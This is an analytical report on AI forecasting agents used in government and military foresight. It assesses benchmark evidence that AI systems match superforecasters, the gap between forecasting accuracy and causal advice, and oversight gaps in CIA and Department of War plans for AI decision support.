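Some public bodies publish their foresight work, which makes it easier to see who is responsible. In 2025, the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future published an AI-assisted study of how humanoid robots might affect society up to the 2040s. The World Economic Forum cites it as an example of adding AI to an established foresight method. Five people put their names to the study, so a legislator who doubts a claim knows whom to ask. Their names don't show how closely they checked the AI's contribution.

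MANTIS4EUR, an EU-funded project listed in the CORDIS research database, is at an earlier stage. Its developers want to combine language models with probabilistic modelling and simulated events to give early warning of economic risks, hybrid threats, infrastructure failures and natural disasters. Partners in EU member states and Ukraine will test the platform in pilot studies. The design lets analysts intervene and change the scenarios, so they can correct the system, but this doesn't oblige anyone to check it.

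### Intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies routinely use generative AI to read and summarise information. Collins (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, reports that analysts in all 18 agencies have access to Osiris, a CIA platform that summarises large amounts of publicly available information. This supports horizon scanning but falls far short of forecasting or making recommendations.

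The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 in a speech at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the coworkers would flag trends for analysts to review, help draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

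Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment and the part a busy policymaker is most likely to read. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may correct it, but may never form the view she would have reached alone. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's own journal, says that these models generate hypotheses as well as summarise and translate, which would mean that the AI coworkers do part of the thinking.

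Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, while SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary of the event, calls it "AI-assisted". Defense One does not report Ellis making a claim as strong as Semafor's, so the report does not prove that the CIA lets AI work alone. Even if no person wrote any of it, someone may have reviewed it before it went out. None of the three accounts identifies the report's subject, its readers or anyone who approved it.

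Public descriptions of supervision are just as vague. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) mentions that humans "would still be looped into the process", which could mean approving every judgement or merely receiving a copy. According to SCSP, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the same event, wanted analysts to be free to experiment widely as long as unrefined AI output didn't reach policymakers. This is a sensible place to put a check, because policymakers may act on a bad draft that an analyst could easily discard. But the CIA hasn't announced McCool's advice as a rule.

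### Military decision support

The US defence department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has published more about its plans than the CIA has. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January includes Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Campaign planning has much more in common with strategic foresight than targeting does, since planners have to consider what an adversary might do over months or years.

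The Department of War unveiled its Agent Network on 25 June, with three regional commands as partners. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will also recommend courses of action.

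The department says that the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk describes people in "supervisory roles", which would mean weaker control if they only monitor the system and can intervene. Commanders who make every decision may still not know which options the agents left out.

The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight but contains no procedure for either. It doesn't specify how long a commander should spend on a recommendation, whether she must record her reasons, or who is accountable for the result if the agents' summary of the intelligence was wrong. The January strategy doesn't specify these things either. It gives each project a single leader, who is accountable for delivering it on time. The strategy's public text contains no rule on human sign-off, but its classified annexes may.

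The strategy strongly favors speed. It directs the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, which could include approval steps that exist only in department policy. It also calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Frequent replacement would leave commanders little time to learn where each model tends to go wrong.

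The department plans to measure how fast it deploys these systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. The strategy includes no measure of how often commanders reject or correct an agent's advice. Without one, the department would find it hard to tell whether commanders are agreeing with good recommendations or approving whatever the agent recommends.

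## How accurate are AI forecasters compared with the best people?

A commander or a health minister has more reason to accept an AI agent's forecast if the agent is at least as accurate as the best human forecasters available. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone whose record places them among the most accurate forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance.

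Three public tests compare AI systems with strong human forecasters: ForecastBench, the FutureEval tournaments and the Metaculus Cup. All three ask about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, and can't be found with a search engine.

### How ForecastBench keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which regularly asks AI systems new yes-or-no questions and scores the answers as events unfold. Half of each round's 500 questions are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. FRI considers the market questions a better test of human-like judgement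 because they often concern one-off events. Answering dataset questions mostly involves looking up a data series and working out a base rate, which language models do well.

ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty, because entrants answer different questions and raw scores would favour those who got easier ones. For a market question in the main tournament, it measures difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market gave an event a 70% chance and it happened. The market's error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.04. Subtracting the market's error gives her an adjusted score of −0.05, and a negative score means she did better than the market.

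ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all the market questions to the forecaster's average adjusted score, and converts the result to a "Brier Index" with the formula (1 − √score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that answers 50% to every question scores 50. A forecaster's overall score is the unweighted average of its dataset and market scores.

### The claim of parity

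In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system has since become the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

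"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally accurate". FRI gives a p-value for each system, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value is 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and DeepMind systems. Researchers usually reject equal accuracy only when the p-value is below 0.05, so none of these results rules it out. But a test with few human answers would often miss a real gap. FRI concedes that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that they fit parity better than AI superiority.

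FRI also reported that 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and adds a system about ten days after it enters. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, but three had fallen back below them by mid-April. Seventeen is far more than four, and FRI's analysis suggests that early rankings are fairly stable, so at least some of the 17 leads are probably real.

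### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, responded within days with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment understands that about eight of them answered each question. Even its most basic commissions use at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

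The age of the baseline matters less than the fact that the people and the newer AI systems answered different questions. Superforecasters haven't become worse at forecasting since 2024, and they may have become better because they can now use AI. But the comparison depends entirely on how ForecastBench adjusts for the different questions. For example, if market prices are more accurate now than in 2024, beating them by the same amount takes more skill, so ForecastBench underrates the AI systems, and it overrates them if prices are less accurate.

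The objection about working conditions is more serious for buyers. ForecastBench shows that AI is close to superforecasters who answer many questions quickly and separately. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals, so a team with time to debate may still be more accurate than AI. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would update the baseline but would address the working conditions only if FRI also changed the design.

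Good Judgment also questions whether the market questions call for judgement. FRI's own examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could answer either largely from statistics.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that superforecasters are still ahead. In that test, an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to its rationale for one meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. The superforecasters' advantage was very small, because a forecast of 92% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared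 with 0 for a forecast of 100%. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the test covers fewer than twenty.

### Did anyone beat the market price?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can get a decent score by copying that price. FRI itself reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

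Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants with the market price in *The Copier Line*, a post on a forecasting forum, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of these entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it reliably.

Adding the superforecasters' average adjusted score of −0.0173 to the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6. The same calculation converts Cassi's score of −0.0220 to an index of 76.6. Both results match the published leaderboard.

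But the post misstates its main result. It says the entrants failed to beat the price they "were shown", when the test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so someone who copied the price in the prompt would do worse than the benchmark by about 0.008 on average. Of the leaderboard's 273 entries, 34 beat the newer price and 69 beat the older one, although Dominus didn't test how many of those 69 leads could be luck. FRI told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament entrants have tools and can look it up.

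The correction for multiple tests is also too strict for the superforecasters. Among 527 entrants, a few will look better than the market by luck, so the best would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to be convincing. Cassi's is 0.004 and the superforecasters' is 0.017. Some correction is appropriate for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had reached the top of the table. But FRI chose the superforecasters as its human standard before anyone had a score, so their p-value comes from a single planned comparison. It is reasonable evidence that they beat the market, though only slightly and on just 57 questions.

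The most useful finding in the post may be how much seeing the market price improves forecasts. ForecastBench runs some basic models of its own both with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9, so their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

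A high market score is therefore mainly evidence of skill at improving an existing estimate. The manufacturer has no estimate to start from, because no market quotes a price on its supplier's failure.

Dominus also found that scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the average difficulty of the questions had risen by 37%. AI progress over the same months was real. Reversing the conversion shows that the best AI system in April was about 0.002 worse than the market's due-date price, and Cassi's system in August was 0.022 better.

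### Ten professionals against ten bots

In FutureEval, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of comparing them on different questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 bots, 111 of them from outside bot makers and the rest its own. It had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its site and their clear reasoning, and they answered 99 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

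Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots by their scores on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the 99 that counted. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happened, the bot team's score on such a question was

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

so zero means a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Suppose that both teams expected the event, the professionals at 80% and the bots at 79%. The bot team then scores −1.26, almost exactly its average of −1.25 for the season. The last column of the table converts each season's average in the same way.

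| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bot team's equivalent if the professionals gave 80% to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, estimated from the p-value | 80% |

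The interval for spring 2026 includes zero, so the professionals' lead could be due to chance. The AI forecasters' improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is about 19 points, four times its standard error, which is almost certainly too large to be chance. Changes in the questions may explain some of it, but Metaculus had seen no clear trend in the first four tournaments and no change close to this size.

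The professionals did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, the professionals would have done at least this well less than 1% of the time. The average scores were still close, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the most recent season, with no significant change since spring. Averaging the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 2. Any remaining gap between the two teams on questions like these is probably small, and either could be ahead.

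### Why nearly every professional still beat every bot

Metaculus also ranked the professionals and bots individually in spring 2026, and nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Individual and team results can easily differ, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the near-tie between the teams.

Suppose two events both happen. One bot gave the first a 90% chance and the second 50%, another bot gave the reverse, and two professionals each gave both events 70%. Under a logarithmic score, each bot does as well as if it had said 67% both times, so both professionals beat both bots. But the bots' average forecast is 70% for each event, which ties with the professionals' average. Averaging helps the bots more because their errors differ and partly cancel out.

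In the tournament, teams of two to ten bots also did better than the top bot alone, scoring around −2 against the professional team compared with −4.51. The professionals probably had less to gain from averaging, because they could see each other's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments. An individual professional's score therefore includes some help from the other nine.

The individual ranking also rewards answering every question, because it adds up points instead of averaging them. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th, although its average score was the fifth highest, above those of six professionals. It may have been lucky, or its 71 questions may have suited it. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49 points per question compared with 25.30 for the best professional, but their 95% intervals overlap widely, so the exact order would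 probably change if all the forecasters answered another 99 questions.

Bots did better against the professionals in the summer. Wilson reports that only four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and that bots took four of the top ten places. This is consistent with bots improving, but the summer field was also larger, at 274, which gives more bots the chance to do well by luck.

### The Metaculus Cup

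The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete against each other. It has about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, which ended in early September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, also reports that AI took the top two places.

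The press accounts are less clear about which systems these were. Hindustan Times says the winning developer was Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot, and implies that FutureSearch came fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August that had the bot laertes first, humans second and third, and the bots cassi and manticAI fourth and fifth. If both accounts are right, at least one bot overtook both of those humans in the last sixteen days, and manticAI lost fifth place.

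Such late changes in the rankings suggest that the leaders were closely matched. De Neufville also notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled, bots would still have taken both of the top two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9), so the summer result doesn't show that the best bots are better than the best people. The spring and summer results are more informative together, because bots clearly weaker than the best people would be unlikely to finish near the top twice in fields of hundreds.

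The human competition in the Cup is also uneven, because anyone can enter and many of the world's best forecasters don't. The scoring favours entrants who are close to the right answer for the longest time, which suits a bot that can update at any hour. Constant updating is useful to an organisation that wants constant monitoring, but it isn't the same as better judgement. According to Metaculus, the autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 and will add about fifty more questions to the evidence.

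### Why trading profits are weak evidence

AI forecasters have also made money on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecast differs from the market's. Its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months.

Making real money against market prices, which are hard to beat, is some evidence of skill, but people mostly hear about the traders who won. Summer multiplied his money about 55,000 times, which takes nearly sixteen doublings. If a million people each bet $35 on a fair coin toss and kept betting everything they had through sixteen tosses, about 15 of them would end up with over $2 million by luck alone. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

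Summer's profit probably wasn't all luck. Few traders stake everything sixteen times, and far fewer of them run AI forecasting companies, so he wasn't one of millions of similar people. But his profit doesn't show whether it came from accurate probabilities, fast reactions or his own choice of bets. It was also only the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

FutureSearch's 6% gain is smaller and even less informative. If a hundred portfolios had no edge, and their returns averaged zero with a standard deviation of 10%, about 27 would gain 6% or more. A company that wants to use trading as evidence should announce the account and the strategy in advance, then publish every bet.

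### Short-range questions with clear answers

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, claims that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The evidence for "equal" is good if "traditional" means questions that resolve within a few months by clear criteria. In FutureEval, ten of the best bots together have been about as accurate as ten professionals for two seasons. ForecastBench and the Cup have different weaknesses, but they also support rough equality. The evidence for "beat" is mainly the summer Cup result and Cassi's small lead on market questions, and either could be luck.

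This applies only to the best systems. The combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as badly as the top bots did in 2024. Metaculus's own best bot, which ran a good model with a single standard prompt, came 18th of 173 in the spring. A ministry that asks an ordinary chatbot about its medicine supply shouldn't assume the chatbot is as accurate as the tournament leaders. It also shouldn't assume that an expensive vendor is better, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that spring.

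The best bots' results are only partly relevant to a question like the ministry's, about deliveries over the next 12 months. The Cup lasts about four months and the spring FutureEval questions all resolved by May, so neither tests forecasts a year ahead. None of the three tests measures whether a forecaster can predict the effect of buying a reserve stock. The ministry could start collecting more relevant evidence by having the agent forecast each supplier's monthly deliveries and scoring the results. With 20 suppliers, it would have 240 scored forecasts within a year, though a single export ban could affect many of them at once.

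## Does accuracy on forecasting questions carry over to strategic decisions?

Strategic decisions depend on what an action will change, often years later and in conditions with no close precedent. To advise the ministry on its reserve stock, for example, an agent has to estimate how patients would fare with and without the reserve. A good forecasting tournament record is still a reason to prefer one agent over another for this work, but researchers have only begun to measure how much of the skill carries over.

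### A useless policy that looks harmful

The ministry may not learn the causal effect it needs by asking the agent for two conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The difference between two such forecasts can be far from the causal effect, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes.

Suppose bad and good economies are equally likely, and a government adopts a policy in 80% of bad economies and 20% of good ones. The policy has no effect on the chance of a recession, which is 60% in bad economies and 20% in good ones.

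Suppose recession follows 60% of the time in bad economies and 20% of the time in good ones, whether or not the government adopts the policy. If four-fifths of adoptions happen in bad economies, recession follows 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of them. If only a fifth of non-adoptions happen in bad economies, recession follows 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% of those. An agent that forecasts 52% and 28% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score will not reveal a problem. But a minister who mistakes the difference for the policy's effect will conclude that the policy nearly doubles the risk of recession.

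The same bias can hide a policy's benefit. If the policy halved the risk of recession, to 30% in bad economies and 10% in good ones, recession would follow 26% of adoptions and 28% of non-adoptions. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, says that if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". That rule works for predicting recessions, but a minister who used it to choose policies would reject one that halves the risk. The guide does, however, direct users to a different tool when they control the condition themselves.

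In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI-caused disaster with over $1 billion in damage would be if the US legislated a pause on training frontier AI models before the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The model answered about 62% with the law and 8% without it. According to its rationale, the law had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would almost certainly need a shock to get through Congress. The 62% therefore mostly reflects what would have to happen before a pause, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to support one.

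### Estimating the effect of an action

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses several remedies, the most reliable of which is to decide at random whether to adopt the policy. If the government in the example tossed a coin, recession would follow 40% of adoptions and 40% of non-adoptions, and the false effect would disappear. Governments can rarely decide national policy this way, but they can sometimes pick the regions for a pilot scheme at random.

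Another remedy is to compare only futures that share the same conditions, such as the state of the economy. With or without the policy, the risk is 60% in a bad economy and 20% in a good one. The comparison works only if the forecaster knows which variables to hold fixed. As Dynomight points out, these include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision influences. Suppose a reserve of the medicine works partly by reassuring hospitals that would otherwise hoard it. Comparing futures with the same amount of hoarding would hide that benefit.

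AI agents have an advantage because they can examine many more scenarios than a human team. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody would ask people for that many forecasts, but that an agent could make them for a modest extra cost. The agent could compare acting with not acting in every combination and average the differences. At least one company tries something like this, according to the same article, but nobody has studied how well it works.

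With more branches, the agent is less likely to leave out an important variable. But averaging can't remove an error that every branch shares, such as a wrong assumption that hospitals will get the reserve within a day.

FutureSearch uses a simpler method, prompting the agent to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome under each option, assuming everyone else reacts realistically. The company limits this method to cases where a single person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A donor choosing whether to fund a project usually meets these conditions, but the ministry might not, because a committee may have to approve the reserve and could sell the stock next year. FutureSearch reports no test of its causal forecasts. It refers customers to the track record of its ordinary forecasts and otherwise relies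 on its own reading of the agent's reasoning.

### Replaying history in a game

FRI has tested whether AI systems handle conditional questions as well as ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that models from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was, but it gives no scores. The experts its author spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

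FRI has gone further in its own published work and tried to score causal forecasts. In the real world, nobody can observe both what happened after the ministry bought the reserve and what would have happened if it hadn't. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets around this by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers save a game at turn 60, change one thing in a copy and let the computer play on. Language models read a report on the state of the game and forecast what will happen next.

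In their causal tests, the researchers either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models they compared in detail made more accurate forecasts of the altered game when told about the change.

A check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. The model had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a dummy condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The most likely explanation for both results is that forecasts are better when the model knows about the change than when it ignores it, but the altered game is still much harder to forecast.

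Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. They have not yet played each branch many times with different random events, so part of any difference between two branches may be luck. In a pilot, ten people made forecasts no better than spreading the probability evenly, so there is no useful human standard yet. The computer opponents follow fixed rules, whereas a foreign government could adapt if it learned of the ministry's plans. The nine models date from 2025 and had no search tools, so today's forecasting agents may do better.

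### Rare and distant events

Forecasters improve when they find out soon and often whether they were right, which strategic questions seldom allow. Good Judgment points out that even on ForecastBench, the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. In Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

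Rare events provide even less feedback. Suppose that losing its whole supply of the medicine would cost the ministry $100 million, and that full protection costs $2 million a year. The protection is worth buying if the annual risk is above 2%. One agent puts the risk at 1% and another at 3%, so they give opposite advice. Twenty years without a loss would be only about 1.5 times as likely if the risk were 1% as if it were 3% ((0.99/0.97)²⁰ ≈ 1.5).

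The best-known evidence on long-range forecasting covers only human experts, not AI. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. Experts therefore have some long-range forecasting skill, but it varies by topic, and the researchers chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance.

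As a shortcut for testing AI, Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and having it forecast them. A model with no information from after 1990 could make thousands of 25-year forecasts in an afternoon. It would be hard to ensure that no later information remained, since later facts easily leak into much simpler tests.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wouldn't trust today's AI systems to forecast global affairs at all. She argues that AI suits problems with stable patterns and plenty of data, whereas geopolitics depends on human decisions, which are often unpredictable. Her argument is too sweeping for short-range questions, on which the best systems now do about as well as professionals, who also have to predict human decisions. It is more persuasive for long-range questions, such as one about alliances in 2040.

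An agent can also be accurate on average but weak in particular fields. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news improved their accuracy on some subjects and reduced it on others, where they gave too much weight to rumours or recent events. The ministry should therefore look for a forecasting record on medicine supply or something close to it.

### When growth suddenly stops

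Many strategic surprises are breaks in a trend, such as an epidemic that peaks or a housing boom that collapses. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can be worse at long-range forecasts of this kind. Each model had to give a range of values instead of a yes or no. One of these values was the 90th percentile, which the outcome should stay below nine times in ten.

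In one experiment, models were given the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and had to forecast the rest, including the decline after a public-health intervention. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and accuracy, because they identified the exponential growth and extended it much too far. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.61.

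Results were similar on real data from 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in US states before the vaccine. More capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but worse at forecasting 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

Yes-or-no scoring can miss large errors in an agent's estimate of how bad an outcome could get. Suppose two agents each give a 60% chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 weekly cases, but one has a 90th percentile of 5,000 and the other of 5 million. The outbreak peaks at 400 weekly cases. Both agents get a Brier score of 0.36, yet a ministry that planned for the 90th percentile would have prepared for 1,000 times as many weekly cases if it had relied on the second agent.

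The weakness may be smaller in agents that know what they are forecasting. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the measles numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models they compared. But when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices and still followed the trend. Its central forecast was about seven million times too high. The researchers limited how long the models could reason in most of these experiments, though in Freeciv the effect was stronger among models that reasoned normally.

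A very high 90th percentile isn't always a fault. In the measles data, the capable models' high values came closer to the peaks of severe outbreaks but did badly in routine seasons. A ministry that fears running out of beds far more than having empty ones might accept that tradeoff if it knows about it.

### Why forecasters underestimated AI progress

Forecasts of AI itself have usually erred in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten observes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. FRI examined an earlier group of forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). For AI advances that did happen, superforecasters had given an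 average probability of 9.7% and experts in the field 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of FRI's work, *Forecasting Research Institute*.

Those averages are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because they include only advances that happened. Anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would score well. Judging the two groups fairly also requires their forecasts for the advances that didn't happen.

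Some experts think the forecasters' errors may come from a single mistake, misjudging the general pace of AI progress. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so that mistake would make a forecaster wrong about many questions at once. Four independent advances, each with a 10% chance, would all happen one time in 10,000. But if all four depended entirely on whether progress was fast, they would all happen one time in ten, so a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance could have been unlucky rather than incompetent.

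Others suspect that forecasters' errors about AI come from their method. Good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which in most fields works better than reasoning from a big idea. In AI, however, reasoning from the idea that models keep improving as developers use more computing power has worked better. This explanation becomes more plausible each year as forecasters keep erring in the same direction.

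Telling an agent to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem, according to the FRI experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten. The agent raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out the consequences. Telling the agent to trust growth trends more would also make the epidemic error worse. The agent needs a reason to expect a particular trend to continue or stop.

Forecasts of more distant AI progress have no track record against which to correct them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some delay between the two makes sense, but a 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily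 on how the questions were worded.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help cause what it predicts, as when a prediction that a supplier will fail drives away its customers, but a forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose the chance of a medicine shortage is 20% if no forecast is published. If the ministry publishes one, hospitals order extra, and the risk becomes 20% plus half the published probability. A published forecast of 20% would be too low, because the risk would rise to 30%. A forecast of 40% would be accurate, but publishing it would double the chance of a shortage from 20% to 40%, and a test of accuracy would not count that against the forecast.

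If a warning leads to prevention, there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose the government acts only if the published risk is above 25%, and acting cuts the true risk from 35% to 5%. Publishing 35% then lowers the risk to 5%, while publishing 5% leaves it at 35%. The agent can avoid this problem by giving both numbers, 35% without government action and 5% with it. These causal forecasts are also more useful to the government.

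Such effects aren't always harmful. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip grows at a steady exponential rate. The chip industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because firms expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

### When many organisations ask the same model

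Suppose that ten countries buy a medicine from the same plant, and that each health ministry has a 20% chance of missing the signs that the plant is about to close. If their assessments are independent, all ten will miss the signs about once in ten million times. If they all rely on the same model, and it has a 20% chance of missing the signs, all ten will miss them 20% of the time. On average, two ministries miss the signs in either case. But when the shared model misses them, no country has prepared and none has spare stock to lend.

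A better model reduces this risk without removing it. If the shared model missed the signs only 5% of the time, the average number of unprepared countries would fall from two to 0.5, but there would still be a 5% chance that no country had prepared. A ministry comparing vendors would see only the improvement in its own accuracy.

Real assessments fall between these extremes. Human analysts read the same newspapers, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can give them the same errors. Different AI models aren't independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when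 they came from different companies. Buying from a different vendor is therefore only a partial safeguard, and may be no safeguard if both vendors use the same underlying model. Some ministries could keep a human team that writes its assessment before seeing the agent's.

### Advice in simulated crises

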